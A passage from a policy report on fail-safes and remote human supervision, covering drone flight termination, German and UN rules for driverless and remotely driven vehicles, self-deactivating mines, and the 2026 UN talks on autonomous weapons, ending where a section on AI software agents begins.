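| End the flight as soon as the link fails | 990 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
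| Wait, return, and end the flight only at the boundary | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Wait, return, and never end the flight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

SORA's target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours, or 0.1 in this table. Immediate termination results in ten times that rate, even though each crash on farmland is unlikely to hurt anyone. SORA also counts any unplanned termination as a loss of control, even inside the operational volume, which discourages hasty termination.

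Termination reduces the expected harm if the chance of an escape exceeds 1 per cent, which is the expected harm from termination (0.001) divided by the expected harm from an escape (0.1). Just after the link fails, the chance of an escape is only 0.05 per cent, because the link usually returns and the return routine usually works. If the drone crosses its boundary with the link still down, an escape is almost certain. The drone's position is therefore a much better trigger for termination than the loss of the signal, provided the position reading is accurate.

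False activations can cancel the benefit of a termination system. If the system goes off by mistake once in 10,000 hours, it causes ten extra crashes and 0.01 expected deaths, which is still better than having no system. At one false activation in 2,000 hours, the extra expected deaths reach 0.05 and the system no longer helps. Over the town, dropping the drone does as much harm as letting it escape, so it should fly on towards open ground if it still can. The example leaves out the risk of collision with crewed aircraft, which would make waiting more dangerous near an airport.

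## German and UN rules for driverless vehicles

Unlike a drone, a driverless vehicle in trouble can stop where it is. German law requires it to stop in a minimal risk condition if it can't continue lawfully or safely. A qualified person must then deal with it remotely.

Germany amended its road traffic act in 2017 to cover cars whose driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. A second amendment, in 2021, allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, and an ordinance added the details in 2022. The government told the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that a national law was necessary because no harmonised international rules existed. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by parliament's research service, matches the two amendments to Level 3 and Level 4 on the international scale of driving automation.

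### The technical supervisor

The 2021 act created the role of technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who assists the vehicle remotely and can approve manoeuvres or deactivate it during operation. The supervisor does not drive and need not watch the vehicle all the time.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the German transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating driverless vehicles, sets the qualifications for their supervisors. Supervisors need a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle, hold a driving licence of the right class and have no more than three penalty points.

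Supervisors may use helpers, who don't need a degree but must have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers must retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. The ordinance does not require supervisors to take a yearly test of this kind.

Under the act, the vehicle must immediately report any impairment of its functions to the supervisor and signal early enough when a decision is needed. Fischer (2025), in a presentation for the German Aerospace Center, quotes the provision for a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle must stop, then propose possible manoeuvres on its own and send the supervisor enough data to judge the situation.

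The supervisor can approve one of these manoeuvres or specify another. Under the 2022 ordinance, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and it may not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger other people. The vehicle still does all the steering and braking. This arrangement is close to Waymo's principle of advice without control, and it too offers little protection if the supervisor misreads a sign or signal and the road ahead is empty.

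The supervisor and any passengers must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. When deactivated, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition rather than lose power in the middle of the road. Before the authority approves a proposed area, the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle) must prove that deactivation and the release of manoeuvres will work throughout it. If that is no longer assured, the authority must withdraw the approval. Mobile coverage is therefore in effect a legal condition of planned use.

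### What the vehicle must do by itself

The act defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on and due regard for traffic. The vehicle must reach this condition without waiting for a command when any of several events occurs.

| Event | What the vehicle does | What must happen before it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing would break traffic law | Stops and proposes manoeuvres | The supervisor releases a manoeuvre |
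| It reaches the edge of its approved area | Stops | A human driver takes over if the trip goes on outside |
| It detects a defect that affects safety | Stops, moving at walking pace with hazard lights on | A person drives it until someone has repaired the defect |
| It loses the radio link | Stops | The link returns and the supervisor examines the stop |

The supervisor must always investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before ending it, and must record the result. The only exception is when the stationary vehicle endangers traffic. The operator must then remove it from the road immediately and investigate afterwards from the stored data.

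The supervisor can't steer the vehicle from the control centre under this ordinance. To drive it manually, a person must either sit in it or walk beside it with a remote control, which may work from no more than 6 metres away and only at walking pace. If the software doesn't move the vehicle, somebody has to travel to it.

A vehicle that loses its link to the supervisor must stop by itself because the supervisor can no longer deactivate it. A network fault can therefore stop a whole fleet at a time when nobody can release a manoeuvre. The act doesn't specify how many seconds the link must be down before this duty applies. The digital-industry association Bitkom raised both this duty and the duty to allow deactivation at any time in its comments on the drafts, *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren & Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2021).

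A vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals may leave the minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates it. This rule might not have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash, because the Cruise car had a steering wheel and its software did not treat the first stop as a minimal risk condition. Germany requires that emergency crews be able to shut down the automation safely and visibly after an accident, and that requirement would probably have been more useful in the Cruise case.

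### A trip that meets a closed road

Suppose a driverless shuttle is carrying three passengers through an approved area in a German town. A water main has burst, and workers have put barriers across the shuttle's lane. The shuttle can only get past by crossing a solid white line into the oncoming lane.

1. The shuttle detects the barriers and finds no lawful way forward. It pulls up at the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights.
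2. It alerts the supervisor, sends camera images and other data, and proposes to pass the barriers through the oncoming lane.
3. The supervisor establishes why the shuttle stopped and whether it had to, and records the answer.
4. The supervisor checks the proposal against the images and releases the manoeuvre.
5. The shuttle checks the road again. A cyclist is approaching in the oncoming lane, so it doesn't move yet. Once the lane is clear, it drives round the barriers and returns to its own side.
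6. The shuttle stores the time of the release.

This procedure suits remote staff, because the shuttle is already stationary and nobody has to react within a second or two.

The procedure becomes fragile if the situation changes slightly, as three cases show. If the mobile network fails after step 1, the shuttle has to wait, even if the passengers can see an obvious way round. If the shuttle has stopped across a tram line, the duty to clear the road comes before the inquiry, but an employee may need half an hour to arrive. If a worker is standing in the hole behind the barriers but isn't visible in the images, the supervisor may approve a path that only the shuttle's sensors can then reject.

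### Driving from a control centre

Since 1 December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed people to steer ordinary cars, buses and lorries remotely. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) is experimental and expires on 30 November 2030. Vehicle keepers must pay for independent research into how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers. According to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, a Berlin car-sharing service will be able to deliver cars to customers' doors this way.

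| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The vehicle | The remote driver, who is also the driver in law |
| Vehicles at once | No fixed number | One |
| Background | Engineering qualification | At least 21, with a licence held for three years |
| Training | Manufacturer's course | Keeper's course on delay, video faults, workload and situation awareness, among other subjects |
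| Limit on delay | No figure | 0.2 seconds, above which the speed must fall |

The remote driver and the control centre must be in Germany. The driver must take a breath alcohol test before work and sit at a station that checks whether he or she is present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the car stops itself. The station must show a 210-degree view and play the sounds around the car, which the driver can't turn off, so that the driver sees and hears some of what he or she would from inside the vehicle.

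The rule on delay is unusually precise. It adds the time a picture takes to reach the screen to the time a command takes to reach the steering or brakes. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the system calculates a lower permitted speed, at which the car travels no further during the delay than it did before:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the calculated speed is 40 km/h. If the delay persists after the car has slowed, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed and gets 32 km/h, then about 26. The remote driver has to slow the car, taking account of the traffic behind.

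Lowering the speed limit is a sensible way to compensate for a poor connection. The benefit is larger than the formula suggests, because a lower speed also shortens the reaction and braking distances. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds, but only about 30 metres from 40 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds. The threshold is also close to the delay at which Chen's participants began to drive worse. The absolute limit of 80 km/h is harder to justify from the experiments, since the tests on real networks supported much lower speeds.

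If the link breaks or an important system fails, the car must reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. The ordinance lets it do so with driving functions less capable than those of a Level 3 car. This is practical because the ordinance covers ordinary cars that can't drive themselves, but it means that the car has only these limited functions to rely on when the remote driver can no longer control it. A separate, compulsory emergency braking system offers some protection.

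### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars that still have someone in the driver's seat. This Level 3 function steers, accelerates and brakes on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the regulation in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

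German law already required a Level 3 driver to take over without delay when the car issues a takeover request. In the text that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, the car must announce this need "with sufficient time reserve" (*mit ausreichender Zeitreserve*), but the act doesn't specify a length of time. Under Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop automatically, but it may not begin this "minimum risk manoeuvre" until at least 10 seconds after the request began. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. During the manoeuvre, the car normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on.

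At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 while braking. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, the request comes when the car detects it. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once, so the driver is not guaranteed 10 seconds to respond.

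The car also monitors whether the driver is able to respond. It must check that the driver is seated with the belt fastened and check for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it can't confirm these within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. When the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that he or she is looking at the road before handing over control.

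These checks would detect a sleeping driver but can't show whether a driver who is awake has understood the traffic. Judging by Lu's experiment, 10 seconds is enough to regain control but perhaps not to become fully aware of the surrounding traffic. The regulation handles this fairly well, because the car keeps driving during those seconds and makes a controlled stop if the driver does nothing. It offers less protection if the driver grabs the wheel after 2 seconds and swerves.

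Few ordinary drivers have used Level 3 cars, so the regulation's figures, though possibly sound, have had little testing in everyday use. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained German approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, reportedly because of high costs and low demand.

### The wider UN regulation

Regulation 157 applies to one function on one kind of road. Governments in the same UN forum have prepared a wider regulation on automated driving systems, including driverless vehicles, and scheduled a vote for June 2026. Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after adoption. If the vote passed as scheduled and the wider regulation took as long, it would enter into force around January 2027, so it would probably not yet be binding in December 2026.

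The preparatory work relies less on fixed figures and calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), an audited safety management system, and incident reports once vehicles are in use. A system that depends on a human fallback must cope if that person doesn't respond, and a system without one must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

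It is less certain how far the final wording binds remote staff. UN vehicle regulations set the conditions for approving vehicles, while national law governs who may operate them and what training they need. Qualifications and staffing will therefore probably remain national matters, even if the new regulation requires manufacturers to show that remote staff can perform the tasks on which the safety case depends.

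Manufacturers want common rules because they can't earn back the cost of a vehicle approved for only one country. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste found that the lack of harmonised rules and standards is described in studies and by companies as the main obstacle to wide use. Level 4 vehicles can get EU-wide approval, but only in small series of up to 1,500. One reason the European Commission gives for this limit is that few vehicles are available so far.

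### How many vehicles, how much proof, and where to stop

Neither the act nor the 2022 ordinance sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. This is defensible because a good ratio depends on how often the vehicles need help, which changes with every software release. But many vehicles can need a supervisor at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, although the ordinance assumes that they need one only in exceptional situations. If ten shuttles with one supervisor meet the same closed road, and each inquiry and release takes two minutes, the last shuttle waits 18 minutes for attention. The authority can attach conditions to an area's approval at any time, so it could set a maximum waiting time. This would serve passengers and other traffic better than a ratio because it would limit the delay directly.

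Bitkom's comments on the draft ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), argued that requiring degrees for staff who help monitor a large fleet makes hiring harder without improving safety. The argument is reasonable, even though Bitkom's members would save money on cheaper staff. The ordinance now accepts helpers without degrees. An engineering degree is decent evidence that a supervisor understands how a sensor fails, but weak evidence that he or she will notice a half-hidden person on a screen. The helpers' yearly test with simulated breakdowns comes closer to measuring the skill that matters, and it would make sense for supervisors to take it too.

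The remote-driving ordinance has a similar gap, because it requires only that the driver has attended a course. The course covers many subjects, including the causes and effects of delay and the limits of situation awareness, which is close to what researchers would recommend. The keeper must check the driver's competence regularly, on real trips or in a simulator, but the ordinance doesn't set a frequency or a standard for passing.

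The hardest question is where a vehicle may stop. The standard of "the safest possible place" gives engineers a goal but does not settle whether a shuttle with a failing sensor should drive slowly for 200 metres to a bus bay or stop at once in front of a fire station. The wrong choice can injure someone. Under Regulation 157, the basic manoeuvre is to stop in the car's own lane, which on a motorway leaves it stationary in fast traffic. Cars that can change lanes automatically may be able to reach the hard shoulder instead.

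The duty to clear a dangerous obstruction "immediately" shifts some of this problem to the operator. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the association Bitkom asks for a workable reading of that duty. It also calls the compulsory full inspection every 90 days disproportionate, because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. However, self-diagnosis is a poor substitute for an inspection if the diagnostic system itself is faulty. The complaint about "immediately" is fair, since no operator can have an employee beside every vehicle. If the rules set a time limit in minutes, shorter for tram lines and the approaches to hospitals, operators could work out how many people they need on the street.

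The regulators seem open to revising the rules. The KBA, the federal authority that approves these vehicles, told parliament that both the technology and the understanding of its legal framework had developed since 2021 and 2022. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records that the Bundestag passed a further amendment to the road traffic act in March 2026. The current ordinance, as amended that May, still requires the 90-day inspection and immediate clearing of the road, and it still sets no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor.

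## Treaty rules on self-deactivating mines and autonomous weapons

A driverless vehicle in Germany must stop if it loses contact with its supervisor. A landmine has no supervisor and can explode when a farmer steps on it years after the war, so treaty law requires some mines to disable themselves on a fixed timetable and limits how often they may fail to do so.

The rules on self-deactivating mines are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention for more than a decade, and their drafts use some terms from mine law.

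### Mines that disable themselves

The protocol distinguishes three kinds of automatic deactivation. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable without blowing it up. Self-deactivation happens when a component that the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out permanently. Self-deactivation is a useful backup because it doesn't require a mechanism to work at the right moment.

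The strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 per cent of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same limits or be laid in a marked and fenced area, which the soldiers must monitor to keep civilians out and normally clear before they leave. The protocol thus allows monitoring to replace automatic deactivation, but only together with a barrier. A camera alone would not stop anyone from walking into the minefield. Scattered anti-personnel mines must always have both mechanisms. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages.

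The timetable does not protect people who enter the area before the mines deactivate. A child who walks in on the third day may step on a working mine. Even after a mine deactivates, it still contains its explosive and looks like a live one, so clearance teams have to treat it as live.

Most countries have gone further than Amended Protocol II by joining the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they self-destruct. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn, so the protocol's limits still matter.

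### How two mediocre mechanisms add up to one in 1,000

The two limits fit together if the backup fails in one mine out of 100:

share still live after 120 days = chance that self-destruction fails × chance that the backup then fails

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

If an army scatters 5,000 mines, 500 fail to self-destruct and 5 of those stay live. Neither mechanism has to be especially good.

The second figure has to hold for the mines in which self-destruction has already failed, and those may not be typical. Suppose that 5 per cent of the faults that prevent self-destruction also disable the backup. The calculation then becomes:

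0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595

About six mines in 1,000 now stay live. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Assumption | Live mines after 120 days, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| The two mechanisms fail independently | 5 |
| 5 per cent of self-destruct failures also disable the backup | 30 |
| The same, but the backup otherwise never fails | 25 |
| The same shared faults, but only 2 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct | 6 |

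A better battery barely reduces the number of mines that stay live, because the shared fault causes most of them. Removing that fault or making self-destruction more reliable would help more.

Some shared faults are harmless. If the battery dies early, the mine can't self-destruct, but provided the fuse needs power, it can't detonate under someone's foot either. Severe cold could be worse if it slowed the timer and made the battery last longer.

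The protocol limits the combined result of the two mechanisms, so a mine with a serious shared fault would break the rule, but such a fault is hard to find. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 stays live, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 mines for 120 days and find none still live. Testing the mechanisms separately is much cheaper because it requires only about 30 flawless results for self-destruction and 300 for the backup. But to test the backup alone, engineers deliberately switch off the self-destruct mechanism in mines that are otherwise sound, so the test could miss the faults that disable both mechanisms.

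### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is a submunition, a small bomb that an artillery shell scatters with dozens of others. It should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a self-destruct fuse should destroy it within seconds. Amended Protocol II doesn't cover submunitions, but the M85 offers a rare chance to compare a self-destruct mechanism's test results with its performance in war.

Before 2006, the M85 submunition was reputed to have a failure rate below 1 per cent, and governments that wanted to keep such weapons cited it as a model of reliability. Israel fired large numbers of M85s into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern estimated a failure rate of about 10 per cent from the duds at strike sites.

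For shells with 49 submunitions each, a failure rate of 1 per cent leaves about one dud for every two shells. A rate of 10 per cent leaves about five duds per shell, or 4,900 from 1,000 shells.

Test ranges are usually hard, level and clear of vegetation, whereas a submunition in Lebanon might have landed on soft soil or in an orchard. A single failure to arm in the air may also disable both the main fuse and the self-destruct fuse, because in submunitions of this kind the self-destruct fuse typically starts only after the weapon has armed.

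Field counts also have errors, because investigators may not know exactly how many shells hit a site or how many duds people have already removed. These errors could change the estimate somewhat but are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The M85 shows that a low failure rate on a test range is poor evidence of a low failure rate in combat. Self-destructing mines may fail at a different rate from the M85, however, because a mine's timer runs for days and does not depend on the angle at which the mine lands.

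The 2008 treaty that banned most cluster munitions exempts certain weapons only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must also weigh more than 4 kilograms, be designed to engage a single target, and have both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. Such a weapon can leave at most nine duds, so the cap limits the harm even if the reliability figures are wrong. The same idea has come up in the talks on autonomous weapons.

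### The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version dated 18 December 2025, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of their targets.

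Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The draft therefore calls for more general knowledge, prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. The table compares the draft's other main provisions with the three conditions for supervising a machine remotely.

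| Condition | What the December 2025 draft asks of states |
|---|---|
| The operator understands the system | Realistic testing, training on capabilities and limitations, understandable interfaces, and measures against automation bias |
| The operator has a good enough remote picture | Nothing specific |
| The system deactivates automatically | Timely deactivation by some means, "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |

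Most of these provisions say that states "should" act, so they are weaker than the prohibition. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph on interfaces, guidance and training, but argued that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

Because the clause says "and/or", a munition can satisfy it with only a radio-controlled off switch or only a self-destruct timer. Jamming could block the switch, leaving the munition to keep attacking after its operator has seen a mistake. If the munition has a timer but no radio, the operator can't stop it before the time runs out. Requiring both would be safer, provided the timer doesn't depend on the radio, for the same reason that a mine has a backup.

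The draft also contains no numbers, whereas Amended Protocol II specifies how many mines may fail and by what day, so an inspector can in principle test a mine and reject it. "Timely" deactivation could mean two seconds for a missile or two hours for a weapon that circles over the sea. No single time limit would suit both, but states could set a limit for each type of weapon, or at least agree on a maximum failure rate.

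### Whether control has to be constant

The sharpest disagreement was over what people must do after launching the weapon. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the Chair had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. He proposed the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which left open the possibility of indirect control.

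The question returned at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a debate on a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully.

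Singapore is right that crews facing incoming missiles have only seconds to act, since the Patriot crews in 2003 may have had as few as ten. But the proposal was for keeping a capacity for control, which is less demanding than constant control because a person can be able to stop a weapon without steering it. Singapore's example also covers only weapons that engage quickly. An operator with a working link to a munition that circles for hours has plenty of time to call it back when civilians arrive, so the problem with incoming missiles is a poor reason to drop the requirement for every other weapon.

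The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, which they could do by restricting the target types, area and duration before launch.

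Turkey argued on the last day that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. It also read the clause on mission parameters as letting a weapon act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. Israel said that people could exercise judgment through system design, operational limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Canada accepted direct or indirect control, before or during an attack.

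On this narrow point the ICRC and Turkey nearly agree, but they disagree about how tight the limits must be and whether they are binding. The ICRC insists that all the listed measures are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada denied that they are cumulative obligations. Turkey said that the text creates no new legal standards and should not be a step towards a binding treaty. According to the record of the preparatory committee that met the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. Under Russia's approach, a state could count a single decision to launch as control, and other governments would have no agreed standard for challenging it.

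Bangladesh, worried about the same outcome, warned that allowing indirect control could reduce human involvement to something "merely remote or procedural", and that wording such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. New Zealand shared a concern with the ICRC and wanted people to carry their decision that an attack is lawful through into action, which matters most on long missions.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the clauses on operational limits and on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The Chair had suggested "control and human judgment". Israel supported the Chair's wording because it thought the older phrase could lead people to read it as ongoing human control. Britain supported it because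 human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control that may be necessary.

The British point has some merit, since a geofence or a timer also controls a weapon. But a machine can enforce a limit without understanding why somebody set it, so a person has to notice if the limit is wrong.

### What changed in September 2026

The July draft required states to ensure that people understand the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on 3 September that "an understanding is difficult to ensure" and that the new wording would ensure only that it "can be understood". His later summary of the final report applies the same words to the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

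This is a considerable loss for the operator. A weapon's behaviour can be understood if an engineer has described it correctly in a manual, even if no crew member has read it. In that sense the Patriot's classification errors could be understood too, but the crews never learned about them. The Chair's difficulty is real, because governments cannot guarantee what is in a soldier's head. But governments can test whether operators correctly predict what a weapon will do in realistic situations, and the text could have asked for that.

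The group adopted its final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September. Officially it was still the 4th, since the Chair had recommended stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch describes what had gone by then:

- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These told developers what makes a weapon's effects possible to anticipate.
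- References to design and development.
- The reference to ethical considerations.
- The wider reference to all international law. Human Rights Watch says that only humanitarian law remains, while the Chair's summary speaks of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader.

The second deletion may matter most for automatic deactivation. Amended Protocol II relies on weapon design, because manufacturers must build mines that meet its limits before soldiers receive them. Nobody can add a reliable self-destruct mechanism to a munition in flight. If the rules address only weapon use, a commander may have to either break them or forgo the available weapon.

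A paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law had been deleted earlier in the week. The Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

The deactivation measure probably remained in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. Nor does it list training or understandable interfaces. The ICRC had pointed out during the week that two of the measures, apparently those on operational limits and deactivation, already required only that a user "can" do these things. A commander who could switch the weapon off but chose not to would therefore still comply with the deactivation measure, although the attack itself might be unlawful.

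Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on late changes. It campaigns for a treaty and has reason to judge them harshly, but Austria also complained that "a few delegations" made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The United States can hardly object to preset limits in themselves, because its own Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area. It opposes new binding rules and, like Russia, holds that existing law is enough.

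The Chair also recorded the group's understanding of which weapons the definition covers. A "specific group of targets" means a group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. If people name only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction. A drone that can only follow the vehicle its operator marked would presumably fall outside the definition, even if jamming cuts its link, so the text's provisions on deactivation would not apply to it.

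The Chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do. A weapon that can select its own targets should therefore meet the definition even when its operator approves every shot. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by claiming that a human is in the loop.

### How well limits set in advance can work

Under the December draft, limits can be set in advance. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. The draft does not require a video feed or a person watching. The Turkish and Canadian readings of the later versions are consistent with this, as is the ICRC's emphasis on effects. A weapon that nobody can contact after launch could comply if its limits are tight enough.

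Whether these limits are tight enough depends on the figures. Suppose a munition searches a stretch of countryside for missile launchers, two civilian lorries drive through every hour, and the software mistakes one lorry in 50 for a launcher.

| Situation | Lorries in the area | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9-hour mission | 18 | 30% |
| 30-minute mission | 1 | 2% |
| 30-minute mission, and an evacuation convoy arrives | 50 | 64% |

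Shortening the mission from nine hours to 30 minutes reduces the risk by a factor of 15 without better software or live monitoring. Yet both missions have a time limit, and the draft gives no reason to prefer the shorter one. The ICRC acknowledges that the measures set no thresholds for area or duration, and argues that this should make them easy for states to accept as obligations. That is a fair diplomatic argument, but without thresholds a state could comply on paper with limits too loose to protect many people.

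The convoy is harder to deal with through limits set in advance. Given the information available, the planner's choice of a quiet half-hour was sensible. A timer would keep running when the convoy appeared, but an operator with a live picture might see the lorries and break off the attack. Software that counts vehicles might also stop the mission if it found many more than expected.

Limiting the number of attacks helps even then. If the munition may attack only once, the convoy still faces a 64 per cent chance of a mistaken strike, but not of more than one. The final session's draft had dropped the reference to the number of engagements, and the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and others in asking for it to be restored. They had a good case, because this limit caps the damage however accurate the software is. The rule of fewer than ten submunitions caps the damage from cluster weapons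 in the same way.

The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Limits set in advance work much better for a tank than for such a bus, because the tank remains a military object for the whole mission.

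The ICRC's other proposal would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase taken almost directly from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The two weapons are similar in that the user sets a trigger and leaves, and neither a mine nor a simple sensor can detect whether a person is surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations against civilians and against wounded or surrendering fighters. An automatic shut-off after 30 days would not address that objection.

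The evidence from vehicles and missiles suggests that limits set in advance protect better than human monitoring when an attack lasts seconds and its surroundings are well known. It also suggests that a long mission in a place where civilians come and go needs, in addition to those limits, someone who can see changes and respond, or else a much shorter time limit. Neither the December draft nor the Chair's account of the final report makes this distinction explicit, but both leave states free to apply it.

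### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November after five days. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

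The conference compromised on the verb "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that this could include a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't guarantee one.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Human Rights Watch said the agreement failed to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable, because the mandate goes further than another round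 of discussion about elements, but the states that resisted binding rules in September can do so again in 2028.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia has already called work in other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty could include numerical limits and a ban on targeting people, since no opponent could veto them, but it would bind the United States, Russia or Israel only if they joined.

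## AI software agents and their human supervisors

The drafts on autonomous weapons depend heavily on limits that people set before launch. Software companies increasingly set limits in advance for AI agents too, which act through a computer and can do serious damage in under a second. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programmers.

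### Commands, files and accounts

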